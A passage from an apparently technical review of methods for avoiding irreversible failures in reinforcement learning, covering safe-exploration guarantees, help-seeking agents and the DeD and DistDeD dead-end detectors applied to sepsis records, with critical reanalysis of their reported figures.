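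For example, if τ is 0.1, the agent needs about 60 tries for a 99% chance of seeing any particular outcome. If the designer has overlooked a gust of wind with a probability of 0.1%, the agent has a 94% chance of not seeing it in those 60 tries, and may then treat a fall as impossible. The guarantee also fails if the wind is stronger between the buildings but the designer has set Δ to 0.

Under these and a few other assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than guaranteeing a small risk at each step. The agent also performs almost as well as the best safe policy on all but a limited number of steps.

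The method entered no unsafe states in tests on a grid of islands and a platform game in which a bad jump can doom the player. Three standard exploration methods, which also used the analogies but had no safety rule, averaged between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and between 83 and 768 in the game.

### Failures that cost nothing, or have already happened

In a simulator, an agent can enter dead-ends any number of times. Shaik and Venkataraman labelled 44.9 million transitions from five physics simulators by searching for a way back from saved states, and 28.3% were labelled irreversible. These labels are an upper bound on irreversibility, because the search can miss a way back, although Shaik and Venkataraman describe them as a lower bound.

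An agent that learns about dead-ends in a simulator will misjudge them if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulated car brakes twice as hard as the real one, the agent will place the boundary of the dead-end region at half its true distance from the wall and treat some dead-ends as safe.

Even when failures during training do no harm, an agent may reach too few dead-ends to learn to avoid them. *Spanner* is a planning problem in which an agent must collect enough spanners to tighten all the nuts. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that learned policies failed on instances with more spanners or nuts than in training. When the program calculated each policy's values exactly instead of estimating them from samples, the learned policy solved every test instance. The paper concludes that the samples had not included dead-ends often enough. The exact calculation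 is feasible only for small problems.

Too little information about success causes the opposite error. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a test in which a network learned a simulated hopping robot's probability of staying upright. The target was 0 if the robot fell and the next state's value otherwise, with no discounting and no signal for success. A value of 0 everywhere satisfies this rule, and the network classified every state as unsafe. A dataset of failures therefore needs successes too, or the network can classify every state as a dead-end.

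An agent can also learn about dead-ends from records of others' failures, such as hospital records. This spares it from failing, but it cannot go back and try actions that nobody took. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) proposes an extra reward, modelled on fear in young animals, to deter an agent from terminal states it has never experienced.

### Finding the point of no return with ten questions

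A person watching a recording can often tell when the situation became hopeless, but labelling every frame would take too long. *When to Ask for Help* reduces the work by using a binary search to find where the states become irreversible. This works because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once in a recording.

For a run of 1,000 states, the program first requests a label for the middle one. If that state is reversible, the change to irreversible states must come later, so the program next requests a label for the middle state of the second half. Ten requests are enough to label the whole run. The same search works for dead-ends, because every non-terminal successor of a dead-end is a dead-end.

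These labels also save the agent many falls, because the warning no longer has to travel back through the dead-ends one state at a time. The program sets the value of any action that enters an irreversible state directly to

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest possible task reward and ε is a small extra penalty. This is the value of receiving slightly less than the worst reward forever. A single labelled fall is enough to mark the jump that caused it.

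The full method, PAINT, also trains a classifier on the labels. When the classifier rates the current state as probably irreversible, the agent requests a reset from a person, so nobody has to watch the training. In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT used 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In a running task where the robot could flip onto its back, it used about 8,700 labels, compared with 3 million for a method that needed one at every step. In two tasks with a robot arm, it requested 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps.

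PAINT still has to enter irreversible states before it can learn about them, so it suits a robot that might drop a mug, which someone can pick up, but not a car that might hit a pedestrian. The paper also warns that if the agent meets irreversible states only late in training, the classifier may label them reversible and delay the call for help.

The classifier also doesn't reliably identify irreversible states. In the maze, it correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places from which the agent could easily have returned. These errors didn't hurt the agent's performance because it had no need to visit those places, but anyone using the classifier to find dead-ends would have got the wrong answer for much of the maze.

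A theorem in the paper bounds the return lost to classifier errors, but the bound is useful only if the classifier is very accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 20,000 times the classifier's largest error in any state. The best possible return is 100, so that error must be below 0.005 for the bound to be smaller than the best possible return.

Binary search is also sensitive to wrong answers. Suppose the situation became irreversible at state 900, but the person wrongly says state 500 was already irreversible. The search then looks only at earlier states, finds them all reversible, and puts the change at 500, so one mistake mislabels 400 states.

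### Asking a mentor

An agent could avoid a dead-end by asking someone who knows which actions are safe. But an agent that asks at every step never becomes independent, so it has to work out when it can act without help.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances over T steps is the agent's chance of surviving. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's. The agent never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

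"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" assumes "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In situation x, following the advice for situation x′ instead of the advice for x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent's regret can approach 1 if it asks on a vanishing share of steps. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own right action, chosen independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. With L = 1, a wrong action can carry a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000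 mistakes. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This holds, for example, when the class has finite VC dimension, which limits how many decisions its policies can make independently of one another, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The sections on the line do not meet these conditions, because their number grows with T.

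The agent then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action, and checks its predictions by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the mentor has not recommended the predicted action in any sufficiently similar situation. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one, because the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach 0 as T grows.

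In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. They prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question again approaches 0. They believe this is the first guarantee of its kind.

Convergence to 0 is extremely slow when situations have many dimensions. With n dimensions, the random questions alone take up a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of the steps.

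| Dimensions | Share of steps with a random question, over a million steps | Run length needed for a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² steps |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use because of the number of questions it asks and because it requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk rises sharply at 3 mm, the measure has to show a large difference between them. Otherwise, the agent may apply advice about the smaller spot to the larger one without asking. Their 2024 paper shows that even a learnable policy class is not enough without local generalization.

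The guarantees are also relative to the mentor. If the mentor always waits at C, an agent that learns to wait there has no regret, even though it falls every time. The mentor's answers don't identify dead-ends either, because they show what the mentor would do in a situation, but not whether the other actions are fatal or whether any action could still prevent failure.

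## Finding dead-ends in sepsis records

Hospital records show which treatments doctors chose and what happened to their patients, but not what would have happened under a different treatment. Fatemi and colleagues designed their 2021 method for such data and tested it on sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills about 11 million people a year worldwide, according to Microsoft's summary of the work for general readers, *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*.

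The study looks at two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Treatment can contribute to a patient's decline. For example, too much fluid in the first hours of severe sepsis can increase the risk of death, according to MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*.

### Which treatments to avoid

Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to look for the best treatment of sepsis, but hospital records contain too few of the possible courses of treatment. A patient followed for 72 hours in four-hour steps has 18 treatment decisions, and with 25 options at each step there are about 10²⁵ possible courses. If a learned policy matches the doctors' decisions 80% of the time, independently at each step, only about 1.8% of patients who stay for the full 72 hours will have received the recommended treatment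 throughout. With a 50% match, the figure is about 1 in 262,000.

*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* gives a real example from a study of a sedative. The learned policy differed so much from the doctors' decisions that the records of 2,531 patients provided only as much information for evaluating it as 3 patients would. In a second group of 274 patients, the effective number was 8.

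Fatemi and colleagues ask which treatments to avoid. Finding the best treatment requires knowing how every other treatment would have turned out, including everything that might have followed. Advising against a treatment may only require knowing that patients in a similar state usually died after receiving it. Microsoft says that the method provably needs exponentially less data than standard methods, but the argument does not extend to neural networks, which the sepsis study uses.

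The data can still be misleading when the question is which treatments to avoid. The 2026 review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. A treatment that doctors reserve for desperate cases may therefore look dangerous even if it helps.

### Three networks and two thresholds

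Fatemi and colleagues call their method Dead-end Discovery, or DeD. It uses three neural networks, which they train one after another on past records.

The first network builds the patient's state from past and current records, because a single set of measurements cannot show, for example, whether blood pressure is rising or falling. At each step, the network combines 44 measurements and the previous treatment with its memory of earlier steps, and compresses the result into 64 numbers. During training, a second part of the network uses these numbers and the next treatment to predict the next measurements, which pushes the network to keep information that helps with that prediction. Training does not use the patient's eventual outcome, so the network could lose information that affects survival but has little effect on the next measurements.

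The second network, the D-network, takes the 64 numbers and estimates Q_D for each of the 25 treatments, with death as the failure. The third, the R-network, estimates Q_R in the same way, with recovery as the good outcome. Both use double Q-learning, which reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate by using one copy of the network to pick the best next treatment and another to estimate its value.

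DeD then compares the estimates with two thresholds, δ_D and δ_R. A treatment gets a flag only if

Q_D(s, a) ≤ δ_D and Q_R(s, a) ≤ δ_R

The theorems do not say what the thresholds should be.

In the theory, a state's value is the value of its best treatment. Fatemi and colleagues instead use the median of the 25 treatment values, because the highest estimate is often high only because of estimation error. They therefore flag a state if at least 13 of its treatments have a low enough Q_D and at least 13 have a low enough Q_R. This protects against a single bad estimate, but it could also flag a patient whom 12 of the treatments would save.

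### A grid with known answers

Nobody knows the true Q_D of a hospital patient, so Fatemi and colleagues first tested the idea on Life-Gate, the grid world in which a drift carries the agent towards a death gate. The grid is small enough for the values to fit in a table, so the test needs no neural networks.

The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Outside the dead-end area, every action has a 40% chance of moving the agent one cell to the right instead. The correct values throughout the dead-end area are −1 for V_D and 0 for V_R.

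Warnings matter most in the cells just outside a dead-end. If the cell to the agent's right is a dead-end, every action has at least a 40% chance of leading there. V_D is then at most −0.4 and V_R at most 0.6, so both values reflect the danger while the agent can still escape.

Such a cell would get a red flag at the thresholds of −0.25 and 0.75 that Fatemi and colleagues later chose for sepsis, even though the agent might still reach the life gate from it.

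### The sepsis data

The patient records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 adults with presumed sepsis and at least 12 hours of data, of whom 1,881 died. The records cover up to 72 hours, from 24 hours before the presumed onset to 48 hours after it.

The researchers divided each record into four-hour steps and averaged the measurements within each step. The 44 variables include age, heart rate, blood pressure, blood tests and urine output. They filled in missing values from similar observations. The 25 treatments are the combinations of five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor.

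Each record ends in either recovery or death. "Death" here means the last recorded point for a patient who was about to die, which may be hours or days before biological death. It can also be the point when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on 75% of the patients, used 5% for validation and kept 20% for testing. The test group contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

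Few recorded steps end in death. If the average patient had 15 steps, about one step in 156 would end in death, and a random training batch of 64 steps would contain 0.4 such steps on average. Fatemi and colleagues therefore made up each batch from 62 random steps and 2 drawn from the final steps of patients who died.

The extra steps help the networks learn about death but also make death look more common than it is. With 15 steps per patient, a fatal step would count about six times as much as any other. If 10% of patients who received a given treatment in a given state died immediately afterwards, the D-network would learn a risk of about 40%. Its outputs are therefore unreliable as probabilities, and Fatemi and colleagues had to choose thresholds by looking at the results.

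Fatemi and colleagues set the red flag at −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R, and a more sensitive yellow flag at −0.15 and 0.85. Even with exact values, a red flag on a treatment would mean at least a 25% risk of death under the best later care, not certain death. They warn against treating red flags as exact mathematical dead-ends. They chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values, so the error rates may be higher for new patients.

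### How often the flags came before death

The table gives the share of test patients with a flag at each time before the end of the record, counting only patients whose records go back that far. The treatment columns refer to the treatment the patient received at that step.

| Hours before the end | Treatment red: died | Treatment red: survived | State red: died | State red: survived | State yellow: died | State yellow: survived |
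|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Among patients who died, DeD raised a red flag for more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before the end, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before the end, it had flagged 2.7% of those patients as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A false positive is any flag on a patient who survived.

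The yellow columns must exclude patients with a red flag, since the looser yellow threshold would otherwise flag at least as many patients as the stricter red one. Four hours before the end, about 40% of the patients who died had a red or yellow flag on their state.

The early figures are based on few patients. The percentages for patients who died are consistent with groups of 185 at 48 hours and 246 at 24 hours, so the 2.7% is five patients and the 12.2% is 30 treatments. At 24 hours, a false-positive rate of 0.6% among at most 2,660 survivors means as many as 17 more flagged treatments, so up to 36% of the treatments flagged at that point may have gone to survivors.

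Fatemi and colleagues describe the 12% as treatments that reduced the patients' chances of survival. The flag does not show this, because it compares a treatment with a fixed threshold, not with the other available treatments. In a true dead-end, for example, every treatment would be flagged even though none could make the outcome worse.

A red flag lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Only 13.9% of those who died had a red flag throughout their final eight hours, so some of the long-lasting flags must have cleared before death. Patients cannot leave a true dead-end, so either these patients were not in a dead-end or the later estimates were too optimistic.

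Of the patients who died, 89.3% had no flags in the first eight hours of their records.

### What happened around the first flag

Fatemi and colleagues then aligned patients by the time of their first flag, red or yellow. They included every test patient with at least 24 hours of data before that flag and 16 hours after it, which left 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. Survivors made up about half of this group despite the low false-positive rates in the table. Those rates apply to a single moment, but survivors can be flagged at any step, and they outnumber patients who died by more than nine to one overall.

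The average values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. After the flag they rose slightly in both groups. They then fell sharply in the patients who died and kept rising in the survivors. Blood pressure and other vital signs diverged at about the same time, as did SOFA, a standard score of organ failure.

Fatemi and colleagues see this as a critical point at which some patients enter a dead-end and others recover. They also argue that the two groups do not differ inherently, because they are similar before the flag. Some of that similarity comes from how the researchers aligned the patients, since no patient's values can have crossed the threshold before the first flag. For the same reason, the values must fall somewhat just before the flag. The divergence after the flag is better evidence that the values track something real about the patients' condition.

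A lead of 4 to 8 hours is only one or two steps, and it is measured against DeD's own flag. In the MIT article, Taylor Killian, who co-wrote the paper, says the model is almost eight hours ahead of a doctor in recognizing that a patient is deteriorating. But the doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply when the values began to fall, which suggests that doctors were already responding to a change. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the decline, and the averages fit both explanations.

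The last part of this analysis compares the treatment each patient received with the one the networks ranked fifth-best of the 25. The fifth-best had a clearly higher value, and Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available, even for patients who recovered.

Using the fifth-best treatment instead of the best makes the comparison more cautious, but errors in the estimates can still produce a gap. Suppose all 25 treatments are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fifth-highest estimate will then be about 0.09 above the true value on average. The comparison needs accurate values for treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, but the records provide the least evidence about those treatments.

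### One patient's record

Fatemi and colleagues also compare the values with hospital staff's notes on individual patients. One of these patients, who died, arrived with pneumonia, fluid in the lungs or both. Each step in the timeline below lasts four hours.

| Step | Hospital notes | DeD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The patient is lethargic with unclear speech, and staff continue the sepsis protocol | |
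| 4 | Doctors insert a breathing tube | |
| 5–6 | Blood pressure has dropped since the tube went in, and staff have started a vasopressor | Values fall suddenly and do not recover |
| 7 | | Presumed onset of sepsis, according to the dataset's criteria |
| 11–12 | The patient is unresponsive, and relatives talk about withdrawing life support | |
| 15 | Doctors record a decision not to resuscitate | |
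| 17 | The patient is still on a ventilator, and the family is undecided | |

The values fell 4 to 8 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis, which Fatemi and colleagues present as an early sign. However, the sepsis protocol appears in the notes at step 2, about 20 hours before the presumed onset. By step 6, a nurse had written that staff were waiting for the patient's brother and might then switch to comfort care. DeD's values are consistent with the staff's view of the patient, but in this case they gave no earlier warning than the staff already had.

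Fatemi and colleagues conclude from the notes that dead-ends exist in the data. The notes show that staff came to doubt this patient would recover, but a prognosis is weaker evidence of a dead-end than a demonstration that no treatment could have worked.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no data from a second hospital, did not ask doctors to review the treatments that DeD advised against, and did not test whether DeD works equally well for different groups of patients. Microsoft says that the system is for research only and that nobody has studied how its warnings would affect doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes.

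### Septic shock and kidney damage

*Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied DeD to septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Its 7,792 patients were much sicker than those in the first study, and 24.7% of them died in hospital. The records covered 46 variables from 24 hours before the onset of shock to 48 hours after it.

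The design closely follows the original, with four-hour steps, 25 treatments and separate networks for death and survival. The highest fluid level includes every dose above 664 millilitres in four hours, and the median dose at that level is 1,180 millilitres, so a single "treatment" in these studies covers a wide range of doses.

Yang and colleagues set their thresholds at −0.16 and 0.84, close to those for the yellow flag in the 2021 study. The table compares the share of treatments that crossed the thresholds in each study, counting both red and yellow flags for the 2021 study.

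| Hours before the end | Fatemi and colleagues: died | Fatemi and colleagues: survived | Yang and colleagues: died | Yang and colleagues: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 48 | 13.0% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 22.8% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 27.9% | 2.4% | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 32.0% | 1.8% | 19.5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 36.2% | 2.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

Four hours before the end, the results were fairly similar. A day before the end, the septic shock version flagged far fewer of the treatments given to patients who died, but also fewer of those given to survivors.

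Yang and colleagues also describe one patient who received a high dose of vasopressor to keep blood pressure up. The patient's heart rate and organ function then deteriorated rapidly, and the alarm went off. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that the method can warn of risky treatment. However, the patient needed the high dose only because their blood pressure was already falling, so the example cannot show whether the drug did harm.

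Yang and colleagues' study does not provide the outside test that Fatemi and colleagues lacked, because its data comes from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital that overlaps with the earlier one from 2008 to 2012. Yang and colleagues also chose their thresholds using their test patients, of whom 1,169 survived and 390 died.

*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing antimicrobial drugs. Patients with sepsis need these drugs, but some of them can damage the kidneys. For each drug, the system estimates the risk of eight bad outcomes, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and learns separate values for the drug's benefits and dangers. It warns doctors when a patient's state crosses a safety threshold and advises against drugs with a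 high estimated risk.

Having several outcomes makes the system more useful than a single signal for death would, since a doctor might accept some risk to the kidneys to treat a life-threatening infection. Kim and colleagues also use learning algorithms designed for fixed datasets. Fatemi and colleagues had suggested this change because their own networks probably extrapolated to treatments with too little data. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists three algorithms for fixed datasets (IQL, CQL and BCQ) alongside the double Q-learning of the original DeD.

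Kim and colleagues report AUROC scores of 0.852 for death in intensive care, 0.923 for dialysis and 0.843 for septic shock. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk estimate than one who did not have it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are good scores for predicting what happened under the care patients received. They do not measure how well the system estimates the lowest achievable risk, which is used to identify a dead-end.

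All these flags depend on an average over possible outcomes. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps most of the DeD pipeline but estimates the whole distribution of outcomes.

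## Earlier warnings from the distribution of outcomes

Two treatments can have the same expected value but very different worst cases. Suppose a network describes each treatment by five equally likely values between −1 and 0:

| Treatment | Five equally likely values | Mean | Mean of the worst two | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40, −0.35, −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.375 | −0.40 |
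| B | −0.90, −0.40, −0.10, −0.05, −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.65 | −0.90 |

A rule based on the mean treats A and B alike, but a rule that flags any treatment whose two worst values average −0.5 or less flags only B.

The return distribution Z(s, a) gives the probability of every possible return after action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is its mean. The τ-quantile is the value that the return stays at or below with probability τ. Conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR_α, is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as the answer to the question "What to expect in the bad cases?" At α = 1 the average includes all returns, so CVaR equals the mean. The last two columns of the table show CVaR at α = 0.4 and α = 0.2.

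### How DistDeD works

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, introduces Distributional Dead-end Discovery, or DistDeD. Like DeD, DistDeD has one network for death and one for recovery, and no discounting, but each network estimates a distribution of returns instead of a single value.

The networks are implicit quantile networks, which *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced for Atari games. Each network takes a state and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the τ-quantile of the return for each action. Training resembles Q-learning, except that the program draws τ at random and weights overestimates and underestimates unequally. For τ = 0.1, an estimate above its target counts nine times as much as one equally far below,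 so the estimate settles where about 10% of the targets are lower.

Training also includes a penalty, with weight β, that lowers the values of actions that are rare in the records. In *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) prove that a penalty of this kind lowers all quantiles of an action's return by the same amount, and that this amount is larger for rarer actions. Their proof assumes discounting and a smooth return distribution, so it does not cover DistDeD, which has neither.

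The penalty counters Q-learning's tendency to overestimate, which is useful when an agent has to choose an action. Using it to judge whether a state is a dead-end is riskier. If nobody in the records had climbed from C, the penalty would lower the estimate for climbing because there was no data on it, and C would look more like a dead-end.

Once the networks are trained, the program draws 1,000 values from each distribution and averages the lowest fraction α of them, which is the lowest 350 at α = 0.35. These averages, CVaR_α(Z_D) and CVaR_α(Z_R), replace Q_D and Q_R in DeD's two-threshold test, where Z_D and Z_R are the return distributions for death and recovery. Because α isn't used in training, a hospital could change it without retraining the networks.

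The average of the lowest values can never exceed the average of all of them, so

−CVaR_α(Z_D) ≥ −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D

An agent that keeps the probability of each action below 1 + CVaR_α(Z_D) therefore meets the security condition. The same inequality means that, with the same networks and thresholds, lowering α can only add flags or raise them earlier, but the extra flags are not necessarily correct.

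### A distribution with only two values

In the exact auxiliary problem, a run returns −1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so none of the values listed for treatments A and B is a possible return. If the true risk of failure is 30% for both treatments, their returns have the same distribution (30% at −1 and 70% at 0) and therefore the same CVaR at every α.

The failure probability q thus fixes the whole distribution. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) derives the CVaR of a payoff with two possible values. For returns of −1 and 0, the formula becomes

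CVaR_α = −min(1, q/α)

On the bridge, with the best actions afterwards, this gives:

| Action | Risk of failure | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk from B | 5.3% | −0.053 | −0.105 | −0.526 |
| run from B | 40% | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1 |
| climb from C | 52.6% | −0.526 | −1 | −1 |
| wait at C | 100% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.5, climbing has the same value as waiting, although climbing saves nearly half the walkers and waiting saves none. A CVaR of −1 means only that the risk is at least α, so it no longer identifies dead-ends.

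When the values are exact, any threshold on CVaR_α flags the same actions as some threshold on the mean. CVaR_α is at or below −0.5 exactly when the risk of failure is at least α/2, so at α = 0.1 a threshold of −0.5 flags every action with a risk of 5% or more. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) proves more generally that when a loss has two possible values, whatever minimises the probability of error also minimises CVaR, every quantile and many other measures of risk.

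CVaR can change a decision when there are more than two outcomes. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) tests an agent on a grid with a safe destination and a risky one that is better on average. An agent that maximises the mean should choose the risky destination, but one that maximises CVaR at a small α should choose the safe one. A hospital might face a similar choice if it scored survivors' disabilities as well as deaths. Killian and colleagues acknowledge that DistDeD handles only a binary outcome at the end of a record.

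The return distribution captures the randomness of outcomes but not uncertainty about the estimate, a distinction Dabney and colleagues make. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients died after one treatment and 3 of 10 died after another. Both records give a return distribution with 30% of its probability at −1, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk of death is about 27% to 33% for the first treatment and about 7% to 65% for the second, because there is less evidence about the second.

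A trained network can still output values between −1 and 0 because it only approximates the sudden jump between them, so some of the spread in its output is estimation error. That spread might be useful in practice, but the inequality above does not cover it. Yoo and Woo (2025) warn in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when a program learns from fixed records, small errors in the estimated return can cause large errors in the estimated risk.

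### Three steps earlier in Life-Gate

Killian and colleagues first compared DistDeD with DeD on Life-Gate, training both on a million random moves. They then ran two deliberately poor policies that lead through the dead-end area, 10,000 times in all. On average, DistDeD gave a warning three steps earlier than DeD.

DeD's alarm threshold was −0.15, and DistDeD's was −0.5 with α = 0.1. If all the estimates were exact, these settings would correspond to risks of 15% and 5%, so DistDeD would warn earlier even if its distributions contained no extra information.

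The thresholds probably don't fully explain why DeD warned later. DeD tended to raise the alarm only once the agent was well inside the dead-end area, but in a cell just to the left of that area, the exact V_D is at most −0.4, already far below DeD's threshold. DeD's networks must therefore have overestimated the values there, and a better estimate of the mean would also have given an earlier warning.

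### The sepsis comparison

Killian and colleagues used 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV for the hospital test, of whom 13.5% died, and divided their records into one-hour steps. They retrained DeD on the same patients but kept its published thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. They chose thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 for DistDeD using patients outside the test group.

DistDeD's first flag came 10 hours earlier than DeD's on average. The lead was similar for patients who died and patients who survived. A survivor may have been in danger when the flag appeared, but cannot have been in a dead-end.

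The next table is calculated from the paper's figures for patients whom each method never flagged. A patient counts as flagged if their state was flagged at any point in the record, so the false-positive rates are much higher than the 2021 study's rates for single moments.

| Method | Flagged among those who died | Flagged among survivors | Deaths among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 41% | 11% | 37% |
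| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.75 | 68% | 23% | 31% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.25 | 86% | 51% | 21% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

At α = 0.05, the setting with the fewest missed deaths, DistDeD missed only 8 of the 167 patients who died, but it also flagged four out of five survivors. A flagged patient had a 16% chance of dying, barely above the 13.5% for the whole group, so a doctor could learn very little about any particular patient from a flag.

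False alarms can also do harm. *Negative Spillover* (2023) notes that too many alarms in intensive care can overload staff and contribute to missed alarms and deaths. Killian and colleagues recognise the trade-off and leave the choice of α to the doctors.

The 10-hour average is also hard to interpret because DeD never flagged 59% of the patients who died. The paper does not explain how the average accounts for patients whom only one method flagged.

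### Where the improvement comes from

Killian and colleagues report a 20% improvement in detection, measured as a relative increase in AUC (called AUROC in the kidney damage study). This does not mean that DistDeD found 20% more of the patients who died. They calculated the AUC by varying both methods' thresholds across their whole range, which makes this comparison fairer than the one at fixed thresholds. They also tested each of DistDeD's two additions separately.

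| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single value (as in DeD) | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Return distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Adding only the penalty to DeD gives 0.769, which is more than four-fifths of the total improvement, without any distribution or CVaR. Adding only the distribution gives slightly more. Once either is in place, the other adds about 0.02. With 167 deaths in the test group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.79 is also about 0.02, so this last step could be chance. (The paper describes the figures for the distributional versions as averages over α in one place and as the best result in another.)

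DistDeD's improvement over DeD may not come from its focus on the worst outcomes. It had a higher AUC than DeD at every α tested, including α = 1, where CVaR is just the mean. In the table of flagged patients, DistDeD at α = 1 also flagged more of the patients who died than DeD did, even though its threshold of −0.5 was much stricter than DeD's −0.15. Its networks must therefore have produced considerably lower mean values for these patients.

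Learning a distribution can improve the estimate of the mean. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary value learning with quantile learning on nine small problems, storing the values in tables. Quantile learning often estimated the mean more accurately when transitions or rewards were random. One reason is that each of its updates has a fixed size limit, so a single extreme outcome cannot move an estimate very far. Ordinary learning was much better on a fully deterministic problem. Sepsis records are highly random, so more accurate estimates of the mean could account for some of DistDeD's advantage, although the result for tables may not carry over to neural networks.

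Tuning may also have contributed, since Killian and colleagues ran 100 trials to choose the settings for DistDeD's networks and penalty but describe no comparable search for DeD. They chose a penalty weight of 0.035. At weights above 0.2, DistDeD did worse than DeD at every α, so more caution in training does not always give better warnings.

Killian and colleagues also retrained both methods on smaller samples of the patients.

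| Share of training data | DeD | DistDeD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.535 | 0.685 |
| 25% | 0.608 | 0.706 |
| 50% | 0.644 | 0.699 |
| 75% | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| 100% | 0.663 | 0.791 |

DistDeD did better with 10% of the data than DeD did with all of it, which is the best evidence that its advantage was not due to chance in one training run. However, its AUC hardly changed between 25% and 75% of the data, then rose by 0.09 with the full dataset. More data alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden rise. The settings may have suited the full dataset particularly well, in which case the AUC of 0.791 overstates how well DistDeD would do elsewhere.

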